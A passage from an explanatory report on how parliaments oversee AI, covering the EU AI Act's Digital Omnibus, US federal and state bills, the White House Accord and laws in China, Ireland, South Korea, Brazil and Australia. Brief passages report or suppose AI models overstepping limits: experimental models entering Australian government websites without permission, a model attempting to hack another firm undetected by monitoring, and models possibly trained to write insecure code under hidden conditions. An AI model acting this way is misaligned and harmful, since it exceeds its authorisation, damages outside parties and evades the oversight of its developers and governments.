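The Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees set up a joint working group to follow the AI Act. Groups like this examine delegated acts and invite the Commission and companies to discuss new developments, mostly in private, according to Euronews (2024). The co-chairs then report to the committees in public sessions. The European Parliament lists regular reports like these in 2025 and 2026. The group has also heard from Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, whose office enforces the Act when EU institutions use AI. He gave members a data protection authority's view of the work in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* (Wiewiórowski, 2026).

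The working group soon found problems. In January 2025, days before the Act's first bans took effect, Benifei complained that the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on them and that the drafting was not transparent. He was right to be impatient, because companies could hardly prepare without knowing how the Commission would interpret the law. The Commission published the guidelines that February.

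National enforcement was in a worse state. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to choose the authorities that would inspect AI systems in their countries. By March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). Marcelin, of the Parliament's research service, also cites researchers who worry that leaving most enforcement to national authorities could make it uneven.

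MEPs have no direct authority over a member state's ministries, so they also have to work with national parliaments. Unlike MEPs, a member of the Belgian or Irish parliament can ask the responsible minister why the country has no inspector. In April 2026 the working group's co-chairs invited members of national parliaments to two "AI days" in Brussels, and the Belgian Chamber of Representatives published a report on the event.

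### The Digital Omnibus

These delays led to the Act's first major revision. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant mainly to postpone the duties on high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. The duties would instead have started after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other support were available, and by December 2027 at the latest for most stand-alone systems.

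MEPs accepted the delay to the rules for high-risk AI but wanted fixed dates. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Parliament adopted this position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and added a ban on "nudifier" apps. The Council and the Parliament reached a deal on 7 May. It delays the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts or toys by a year, to 2 August 2028.

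The negotiators also restored a safeguard the Commission had wanted to drop. Providers who decide their own system is exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it in a public database, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. Without the database, inspectors would struggle to find out who had claimed an exemption.

The final vote on 16 June was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the figures for each political group.

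| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
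| Members without a group | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The three groups furthest to the right accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions. Their members mostly wanted to cut more of the Act, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Greens and the Left objected to reopening the Act at all and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail". Yet most Greens voted for the deal, probably because they wanted its ban on nudifiers. Nationality mattered too, as 57 of the 73 French members who voted abstained.

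The law came into force on 27 July, six days before the original duties would have started. It had taken just over eight months, compared with 39 months for the AI Act. Parliaments can evidently move fast when a deadline is close and both sides want the result.

### Was the delay justified?

The case for the delay was mainly practical. Companies can follow technical standards to show that a system complies, but the standards weren't ready. The Commission had also missed its February deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, as Biometric Update's *EU Parliament backs delaying AI Act deadlines for biometrics, high-risk applications* noted. Without these documents, a small company making recruitment software could have spent heavily on lawyers and still misjudged what the law required. Joerg Heidrich, a German IT lawyer, considered the original timetable practically impossible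 to meet, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*.

Supporters disagreed on what the delay was for. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative and one of the two rapporteurs, told the Parliament that she was "pressing the pause button" to help entrepreneurs. The other rapporteur, the Irish liberal Michael McNamara, presented the deal as a way to make the law certain while preserving its structure, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. McNamara also co-chairs the working group that monitors the Act, so he knew its practical problems well, but he now monitors a timetable he negotiated.

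Opponents of the delay had a good argument. High-risk systems help decide who gets a job, a university place or a welfare payment, and their mistakes will go on harming people while the duties are suspended. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also normally allows a type of system that is on the market before the duties begin to stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. Each month of delay therefore exempts more systems. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027, for example, could sell it to private employers for years afterwards without meeting the duties.

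The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the omnibus from the other direction. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the omnibus's changes are mostly cosmetic. In her view, companies will face the same requirements in 2027, and the EU has only given itself more time.

On balance, a delay was hard to avoid by the spring of 2026, because enforcing rules that nobody had explained would have been unfair and probably ineffective. The delay arose mainly because the Commission, the standards bodies and most governments were late with work that the Act had given them years to do, rather than because of AI's speed. The rules for developers of general-purpose models, the fastest-moving part of the industry, stayed on schedule, partly because a single office in Brussels enforces them.

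Under the omnibus, the AI Office will also supervise AI systems when the same corporate group makes both the system and the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and banking. If a national authority asks it to act against such a system, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. MEPs had asked for enough specialist staff. Under the final text, the Commission "should" provide them, subject to the EU's budget. MEPs vote on that budget every year, so they can check whether it funds the staff.

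Because MEPs insisted on fixed dates, the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late again. Only another law can postpone the duties.

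## What have lawmakers done in the two countries where the leading AI companies are based?

Congress could do more about frontier AI than any other legislature. The European Commission can fine American developers that sell models in Europe, but they do most of their training and testing in the United States, under American law. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring developers to test frontier models, report accidents or delay a release. Several states had passed disclosure rules, and the President had made a voluntary agreement with the companies. China, where most of the other leading developers are based, has no general AI law, and its ministries write most of the rules.

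### Three years of hearings and reports

In May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most capable models. That September the subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed an independent body to issue the licences, but Congress never voted on the idea.

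The same month, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held the first of his "AI Insight Forums". Dozens of senators met for six hours with technology executives, including Altman, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. The meeting was closed to the public, which let senators ask basic questions without embarrassment but kept voters from hearing the executives' answers. The Information's newsletter *Why Musk-Altman-Zuckerberg Summit is a Sideshow; Nvidia Adds Databricks to Investment Portfolio* predicted at the time, correctly so far, that officials and judges would have more influence over AI than Congress in the near term, and perhaps for several years.

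A bipartisan Senate group that Schumer formed published a roadmap in May 2024. It recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards, but there was "little follow up", according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). In December 2024 a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats produced 89 recommendations and favoured regulating AI step by step, mainly through the agencies that already covered each industry. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* traces one proposal in a 2026 bill to the task force. The proposal would give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the American counterpart of AISI, a basis in law. The centre currently tests models only if the companies agree, and officials have renamed it twice.

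Congress has passed laws on particular uses of AI. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The annual defence act for 2026 included provisions on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Neither act requires developers of frontier models to test them or report what went wrong.

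### The bills of 2026

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The largest developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, and the auditors would have full access to the developers' records, staff and systems. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage. The harm would have to come from a model that helped to develop a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or acted without meaningful human oversight, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A definition based on harm won't go out of date as chips improve, although someone would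 still have to judge which risks are foreseeable.

The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its authors divided it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills carrying most of the package passed the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

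Obernolte put the safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which he introduced on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Their duties depend on their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). On 19 November Trahan outlined a tougher version that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to these changes by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

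In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating their own bill, which would make companies show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). OpenAI supported the talks. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical and thought the result might let the industry police itself (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and both senators said that the committee would not act before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

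That day Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a different bill immediately, which PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* identifies as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

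Warner asked for unanimous consent on the bill, which any single senator can block, and Cruz blocked it. Cruz argued that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He had some reason to complain of haste, since the bill was so new that it had no number, but his own talks had not produced an agreed text.

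Hawley would rely more on the courts. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wants companies to be liable for damage by AI agents they designed recklessly, and users to be liable for deploying agents recklessly. If a badly designed agent shut down a hospital's emergency department, the hospital could sue the developer. Courts could apply this rule to models that did not exist when Congress voted, so it would cope well with fast progress. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, the company holds most of the evidence about the design, and no company could pay for the worst catastrophes. Hawley also supports compulsory testing before release. Other members of Congress want a federal ban on superintelligence or a compulsory "kill switch".

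The elections on 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They will be able to pass bills in the House but not make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a determined minority. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

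The new majorities can investigate at once, because committees don't need the President's approval to issue subpoenas. Members have promised hearings on AI companies and on the administration's chip exports, but they have not decided who will lead the work on AI. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee. Some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. More than two dozen House members from both parties have already formed an AI caucus, which plans to investigate the causes of AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond.

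### What did the state legislatures pass?

American states can usually legislate where Congress has not. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

California has the most leverage because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based there. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and allowed the state to sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, then wrote SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

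SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and has the strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use only inside the company.

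New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
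|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Must publish | A safety plan, and a report on each new frontier model | A safety plan and related disclosures |
| Must report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
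| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Neither law lets the state stop a release, and the fines are small for these companies. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The June draft in Congress would have allowed fines of $1 million per violation per day, which would add up if a company refused to comply for months. The state laws probably work more by embarrassing a company that breaks its own published plan, and by giving a prosecutor something definite to check. But each company writes its own plan, so one that promises little can comply easily.

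Illinois has addressed part of that weakness. It became the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, of whether developers follow their own safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

California's law also requires a state department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model" to keep up with the technology. The legislature would still have to pass an amendment to change the definitions.

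Anthropic and OpenAI took part in negotiations over Illinois's law and influenced New York's. OpenAI's Chris Lehane uses the term "reverse federalism" for creating a national standard through similar state laws before Congress acts. Companies are less likely to fight rules they helped to shape, but their involvement also looks a lot like the regulatory capture that the Lords committee warned about. However, none of the companies asked for annual audits to be the only check on them, and the details are public.

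In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Musk's AI company, xAI, and the US Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement that mostly requires companies to give people notice.

### Should federal law override the states?

Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can bar states from legislating on a subject entirely. Disagreement over preemption has probably delayed a federal AI law more than any other issue.

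In May 2025 the US House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Supporters tried again later that year, but bipartisan opposition stopped them, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026).

The administration then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge these laws in court, and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws they considered "onerous". In March 2026 the White House also published a framework asking Congress for a national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which a federal scheme would override laws like Colorado's where they conflict.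 Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the President nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

Supporters of federal preemption argue that 50 sets of state rules are costly and sometimes contradictory. Matt Schruers, who runs the tech trade group CCIA, gave the example of online safety laws that require a company to check its users' ages but restrict the personal data it would need to do so. He thinks small businesses suffer most and that some services may leave states with difficult rules (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA's economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through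 extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

The burden on small businesses is a reasonable argument against laws on everyday uses of AI, but a weak one against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose main duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. A better argument for federal rules on frontier models is that the harm from a cyberattack or an engineered disease would not be confined to one state. California's rules also affect the whole country, though people in other states can't vote for its legislators.

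Opponents reply that Congress has proposed removing state protections before providing its own. The June draft would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build models, but left states free to regulate how people use AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". In September 2026, 26 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress not to override state laws and to let state officials enforce any federal ones.

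The disagreement has narrowed. Fiefia would leave the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and Obernolte accepts that states should have their own "lane". The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar new state duties for developers in only three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports.

Trahan's rewrite would make the federal rules a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. Someone would still have to decide which law is stricter. If the federal law gave companies 72 hours to report any serious incident, and a state law gave them 24 hours but covered fewer kinds of incident, a judge might reasonably rule either way.

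Congress now looks unlikely to broadly override state AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has opposed efforts to do so. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), its advice to clients, the law firm WilmerHale expects federal rules to add to state laws instead of replacing them. Wiener will be in the new House, where he can argue for the approach he took in his California legislation.

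### The White House Accord

On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only systems that exceed human abilities.

The companies promised four layers of control. They will monitor their models during training and use, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, as will an outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text, including a line that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

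The Accord is a voluntary agreement, not a law, though its signatories call it "morally binding," according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that it carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe how they test.

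Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring missed several attempts by its model to hack another firm, and tells the company's board. Under the Accord, nobody has to tell Congress or the public, and no court can order the company to fix the fault. A congressional committee could subpoena the audit, but only if its members knew to ask for it. Under a law like Warner's, a federal board would receive an incident report, and members of Congress could question the board's officials, examine its work and change its budget.

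An agreement with one President may also not last beyond his term. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump cancelled it soon after returning to office.

The case for the Accord is that it happened quickly and covers six important companies, including several rivals at the frontier, while the bills in Congress do not yet bind anyone. On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). If the auditors prove competent and independent, Congress will have a working system that it could write into law.

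Members' reactions did not follow party lines exactly. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, had lunch with the President and the executives and praised their statement of principles, but did not commit to any legislation. He had said a day earlier that Congress should not "hyper-regulate" AI or the country would lose the race to China, according to The New Indian Express's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock market flotations in history would put safety ahead of their share price. Tillis saw the meeting as the start of a process that might lead to certification like that for international quality management standards.

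Some executives wanted an exemption from antitrust law so that they could cooperate, and a part in writing the rules. Hawley rejected both, saying "no, no, no". Under the Accord, the companies already meet regularly to agree on safety standards, without the regulator or legislators who would normally set them.

Cantwell published her own plan a week after the signing. It includes federal safety standards, independent audits before release and a direct line to China for AI emergencies, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. As committee chair, she will be able to hold hearings on it.

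### Dependence on a rival country's models

Most complaints in Congress about concentration concern American companies. But on 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees warned in a report that American businesses are coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs gave Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. They thought that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

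The developer may have trained these models to write insecure code in some circumstances or to give slanted answers, and businesses may come to rely on future versions that might not arrive. Testing can reveal some faults from training, but nobody can be sure of finding a well-hidden one. There is therefore a much stronger case for keeping such models out of a power station than out of a restaurant app.

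The chairs' remedy could concentrate AI further in a few companies. Contractors who had to give up Chinese models would often turn to the leading American companies unless good American open models were available. The recommendation to build up such models therefore matters, but it is the slowest and most expensive part of the plan.

Congress has moved faster on chip exports than on AI safety. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to* that by 3 December leaders in both chambers had agreed to attach three export bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chip-making equipment. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so these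 three will probably become law, while the safety bills wait for the next Congress.

The chip bills were helped by both parties' view of China as a rival and by a security scandal at Nvidia that had weakened the company's lobbying. The year before, Nvidia had got a similar measure removed from the defence bill. The chip bills would affect developers in China and the companies that supply them, but would not require any American developer to make its models safer.

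### China's legislature

China's constitution makes the National People's Congress the highest organ of state power. Its nearly 3,000 deputies meet once a year, usually for about a week in March. A Standing Committee of about 170 members passes most laws during the rest of the year. The Communist Party sets the priorities and decides the top appointments, and the full Congress has never rejected a bill that the leadership put before it.

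For a while China seemed likely to pass a comprehensive AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft in its 2023 and 2024 plans of bills to submit to the Standing Committee. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law with a national AI office and a list of activities that would need a permit. But the State Council's 2025 plan dropped the draft and mentioned only legislative work on AI's "healthy development". In October 2025 the Standing Committee instead amended the Cybersecurity Law. A new article supports AI research and calls for ethical rules and better monitoring of risks, but sets no detailed duties for developers.

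Most of China's detailed AI rules come from government agencies, above all the Cyberspace Administration of China, which is also the office of a Party commission. It published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and issued the final version with six other agencies that July. The rules took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. The EU's requirements for general-purpose models took effect two years later.

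The Chinese rules apply to services offered to the public. They don't cover models that a company develops or uses only internally, so they would do little to address an accident during testing. Providers must use lawful training data and keep their output in line with "core socialist values". Those whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

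Ministries have several advantages over the legislature in regulating AI. They can issue rules labelled "interim" and revise them when the technology changes. They draw their powers and penalties from laws the Standing Committee had already passed on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Leaving the work to ministries also lets the leadership postpone decisions that a general law would force, namely how strictly to regulate an industry it wants to grow and which ministry should be in charge.

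This is a faster response to the pace of AI development than any parliament in Europe or America has managed, but it is not oversight as those parliaments understand it. Deputies can submit proposals that agencies must answer. They can't call ministers and companies to hostile public hearings, and voters can't replace the leadership that directs them. Some deputies also run large technology companies. Lei Jun, the founder of the electronics company Xiaomi, proposed stronger rules against AI face-swapping and voice cloning at the March 2025 session.

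## What can parliaments do in countries where no leading AI company is based?

Kenyans, Brazilians and Australians mostly use AI models that companies trained abroad under foreign laws. Their parliaments find it at least as hard as Britain's parliament does to summon those companies' managers or see their test results, and many have few researchers to explain the technology to members. A foreign company that dislikes a small country's rules can stop selling there.

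Some of these countries have more to bargain with than others. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which can also rely on EU law. South Korea has AI developers such as Naver, and its factories make most of the specialised memory in advanced AI chips. Brazil has more than 200 million people, and Australia attracts a lot of investment in data centres. Kenya has an active technology industry but imports most of its AI.

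### Ireland

The Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, has a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence drawn from both houses. Its first interim report, published in December 2025, made 85 recommendations. The national broadcaster, RTÉ, reported that members wanted an immediate, coordinated response across government, led by a new AI Office, and that they asked for their committee to become permanent.

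A second report followed in June 2026, with 39 recommendations. Its main recommendation was an AI Office outside any government department, according to FoxxeLabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026). The third, in November, contained 64 recommendations, including a ban on smart glasses that can secretly record people, according to The Journal's *'Smart glasses' that can secretly record people could be banned*. Members also wanted criminal liability for people who design or deploy systems that can make intimate images of real people without their consent. They also proposed a rapid-response plan for AI interference in elections, according to BNT's Bulgarian news report *В Ирландия предлагат забрана на умните очила заради тайното заснемане*. In 2025 a fake news video had announced that Catherine Connolly was withdrawing from the presidential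 race, which she won.

The committee had made 188 recommendations in under 11 months, but the government wrote Ireland's AI law to a timetable set by the EU. Ministers published the bill on 19 June 2026 and scheduled its first full debate for 24 June. That gave the parliamentary researchers Lynch and Davis (2026) a few days to explain its 139 sections to members in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, and they ran out of time for a planned detailed comparison with other EU countries. A separate committee on enterprise had held four hearings on an outline of the bill but had not yet published its findings.

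Ireland's parliament passed the bill without amendment, and President Connolly signed it on 21 July, according to Mondaq's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 Signed Into Law* (2026). The lack of scrutiny did less damage than it might have, because the EU's AI Act already imposed the duties on companies and the Irish Act sets out who enforces them and how. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, demand documents and data on training and testing, take a product apart to see how it works, and prohibit a system that endangers people's health, safety or rights, according to Mondaq's *Ireland's New AI Enforcement Framework*.

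The committee got half of what it wanted for the AI Office. The office is an independent body, although the minister appoints its board on the recommendation of the state's recruitment service. But existing regulators, such as the central bank and the Data Protection Commission, handle enforcement, and the office coordinates them. An earlier outline would have made the office an enforcement authority too. According to Mondaq's *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role* (2026), EU law requires a country's single point of contact to be an enforcement authority. Ministers planned to correct this by regulation.

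The Data Protection Commission has the most experience of dealing with foreign developers. It supervises many of them for the whole EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Between 2021 and 2025 it dealt with companies over about 180 AI products, according to ITPro's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. The companies included Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's DeepSeek. Its chair, Des Hogan, told the AI committee in February 2026 that the pace of AI had "taken everyone by surprise", according to The Irish Times' *Changes to make online world safer have ‘not been sufficient’* (2026). The commission's dealings with companies over AI had increased sixfold since 2021.

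EU membership gives Ireland power over companies but means that Irish parliamentarians cannot make some decisions themselves. After Grok produced sexualised images of adults and children, the committee questioned the Irish minister for AI, Niamh Smyth. But the European Commission was investigating X, the platform that offers Grok, and only the Commission could impose the fine of up to 6 per cent of annual turnover described in The Irish Times' *Social networks could be treated as publishers if they host illegal content* (2026). Jeremy Godfrey, head of Ireland's media regulator, could not discuss the case with members because the investigation was still under way. He suggested banning AI systems that can make such images, which the EU did a few months later.

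### South Korea

In December 2024, South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which merged 19 bills and took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act provides money and support for the AI industry and places duties on companies. Providers must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and label realistic artificial images, sound and video. Systems with a large effect on people's lives, such as those used in medicine, hiring and lending, need risk management and human supervision. Developers of the most capable models, trained with at least 10^26 operations, must assess and reduce safety risks and report the results to the science ministry.

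The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market or its users. A foreign provider without an office in the country must appoint a local representative if it passes any of three thresholds: total annual revenue of 1 trillion won, revenue from AI services of 10 billion won, or an average of a million South Korean users a day. The representative handles safety reports and dealings with the ministry, so officials do not have to pursue the company abroad.

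The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, or about a fiftieth of what California can impose for a single violation. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, to give companies time to adapt. A fine this small would hardly persuade a large developer to comply, though it might do so to protect its reputation and its relations with the government.

### Brazil

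The two chambers of Brazil's Congress have passed different AI bills. The lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, approved a short bill of general principles in 2021. The Senate thought it inadequate and appointed a commission of legal experts, who spent most of 2022 taking evidence and drafting a replacement. Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, introduced a version of their text as Bill 2338/2023, and the Senate approved it in December 2024.

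The Senate's bill classifies AI systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does. It would ban some uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and give people affected by high-risk systems the right to receive an explanation and challenge decisions. Developers would have to disclose which copyrighted works they used in training and pay for using them. The data protection authority would coordinate the existing regulators. A company could face a fine of up to 50 million reais for each violation, but no more than 2 per cent of its group's turnover in Brazil.

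The bill was still before the Chamber in May 2026. If deputies change it, it must go back to the Senate. Neither chamber has rushed, and because the jurists began work before the release of ChatGPT, parts of the bill have already had to be rewritten to cover generative AI. The copyright rules are among the most disputed. Musicians and publishers want payment, while technology companies argue that the cost would drive AI development out of Brazil.

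### Australia

The Australian Senate's committee on AI made 13 recommendations in November 2024, chiefly a new law on high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy. ArtsHub's *Beacon of hope as Senate releases final report to stop AI theft* lists them all, including a proposal to classify general-purpose models as high-risk by name. The committee wanted stricter testing and transparency for these models partly because their developers had been unhelpful. TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* quotes its complaint about their "disappointing avoidance" of its questions. ScreenHub's *'Unprecedented theft'* reports that the committee's chair, Tony Sheldon, compared the evidence of Amazon, Google and Meta to "a cheap magic trick".

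The Australian Government (2026) took 16 months to reply. In April 2026 it chose to rely on existing laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and safety at work, and to change them where necessary. It was setting up an AI Safety Institute with A$29.8 million over four years to test frontier models and advise regulators, but stressed that the institute would not be a regulator.

That policy lasted about seven months. In June, American export controls briefly cut Australian researchers and companies off from the most advanced models. It then emerged that experimental OpenAI models had entered Australian government websites without permission during training, including a portal with statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI apologised, partly for taking months to identify the problem and tell the government, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends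 oversight of AI companies*. A country can therefore be affected by a model that nobody there has bought, and its government may learn of this only when the developer chooses to report it.

A new committee of both houses of Australia's parliament wrote to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 12 October with early recommendations, in a letter signed by its Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair. On 10 November the government announced mandatory rules for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly. A new safety regulator would enforce the rules, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026).

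The committee's final report contains 46 recommendations. The committee recommends giving evaluators "employee-like access" to systems inside the companies and creating a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. It also proposes barring regulators from using companies' mandatory reports of possible unauthorised activity to punish those companies, though regulators could still investigate independently. This protection makes honest reports more likely, because a company might otherwise weigh each disclosure against a possible fine.

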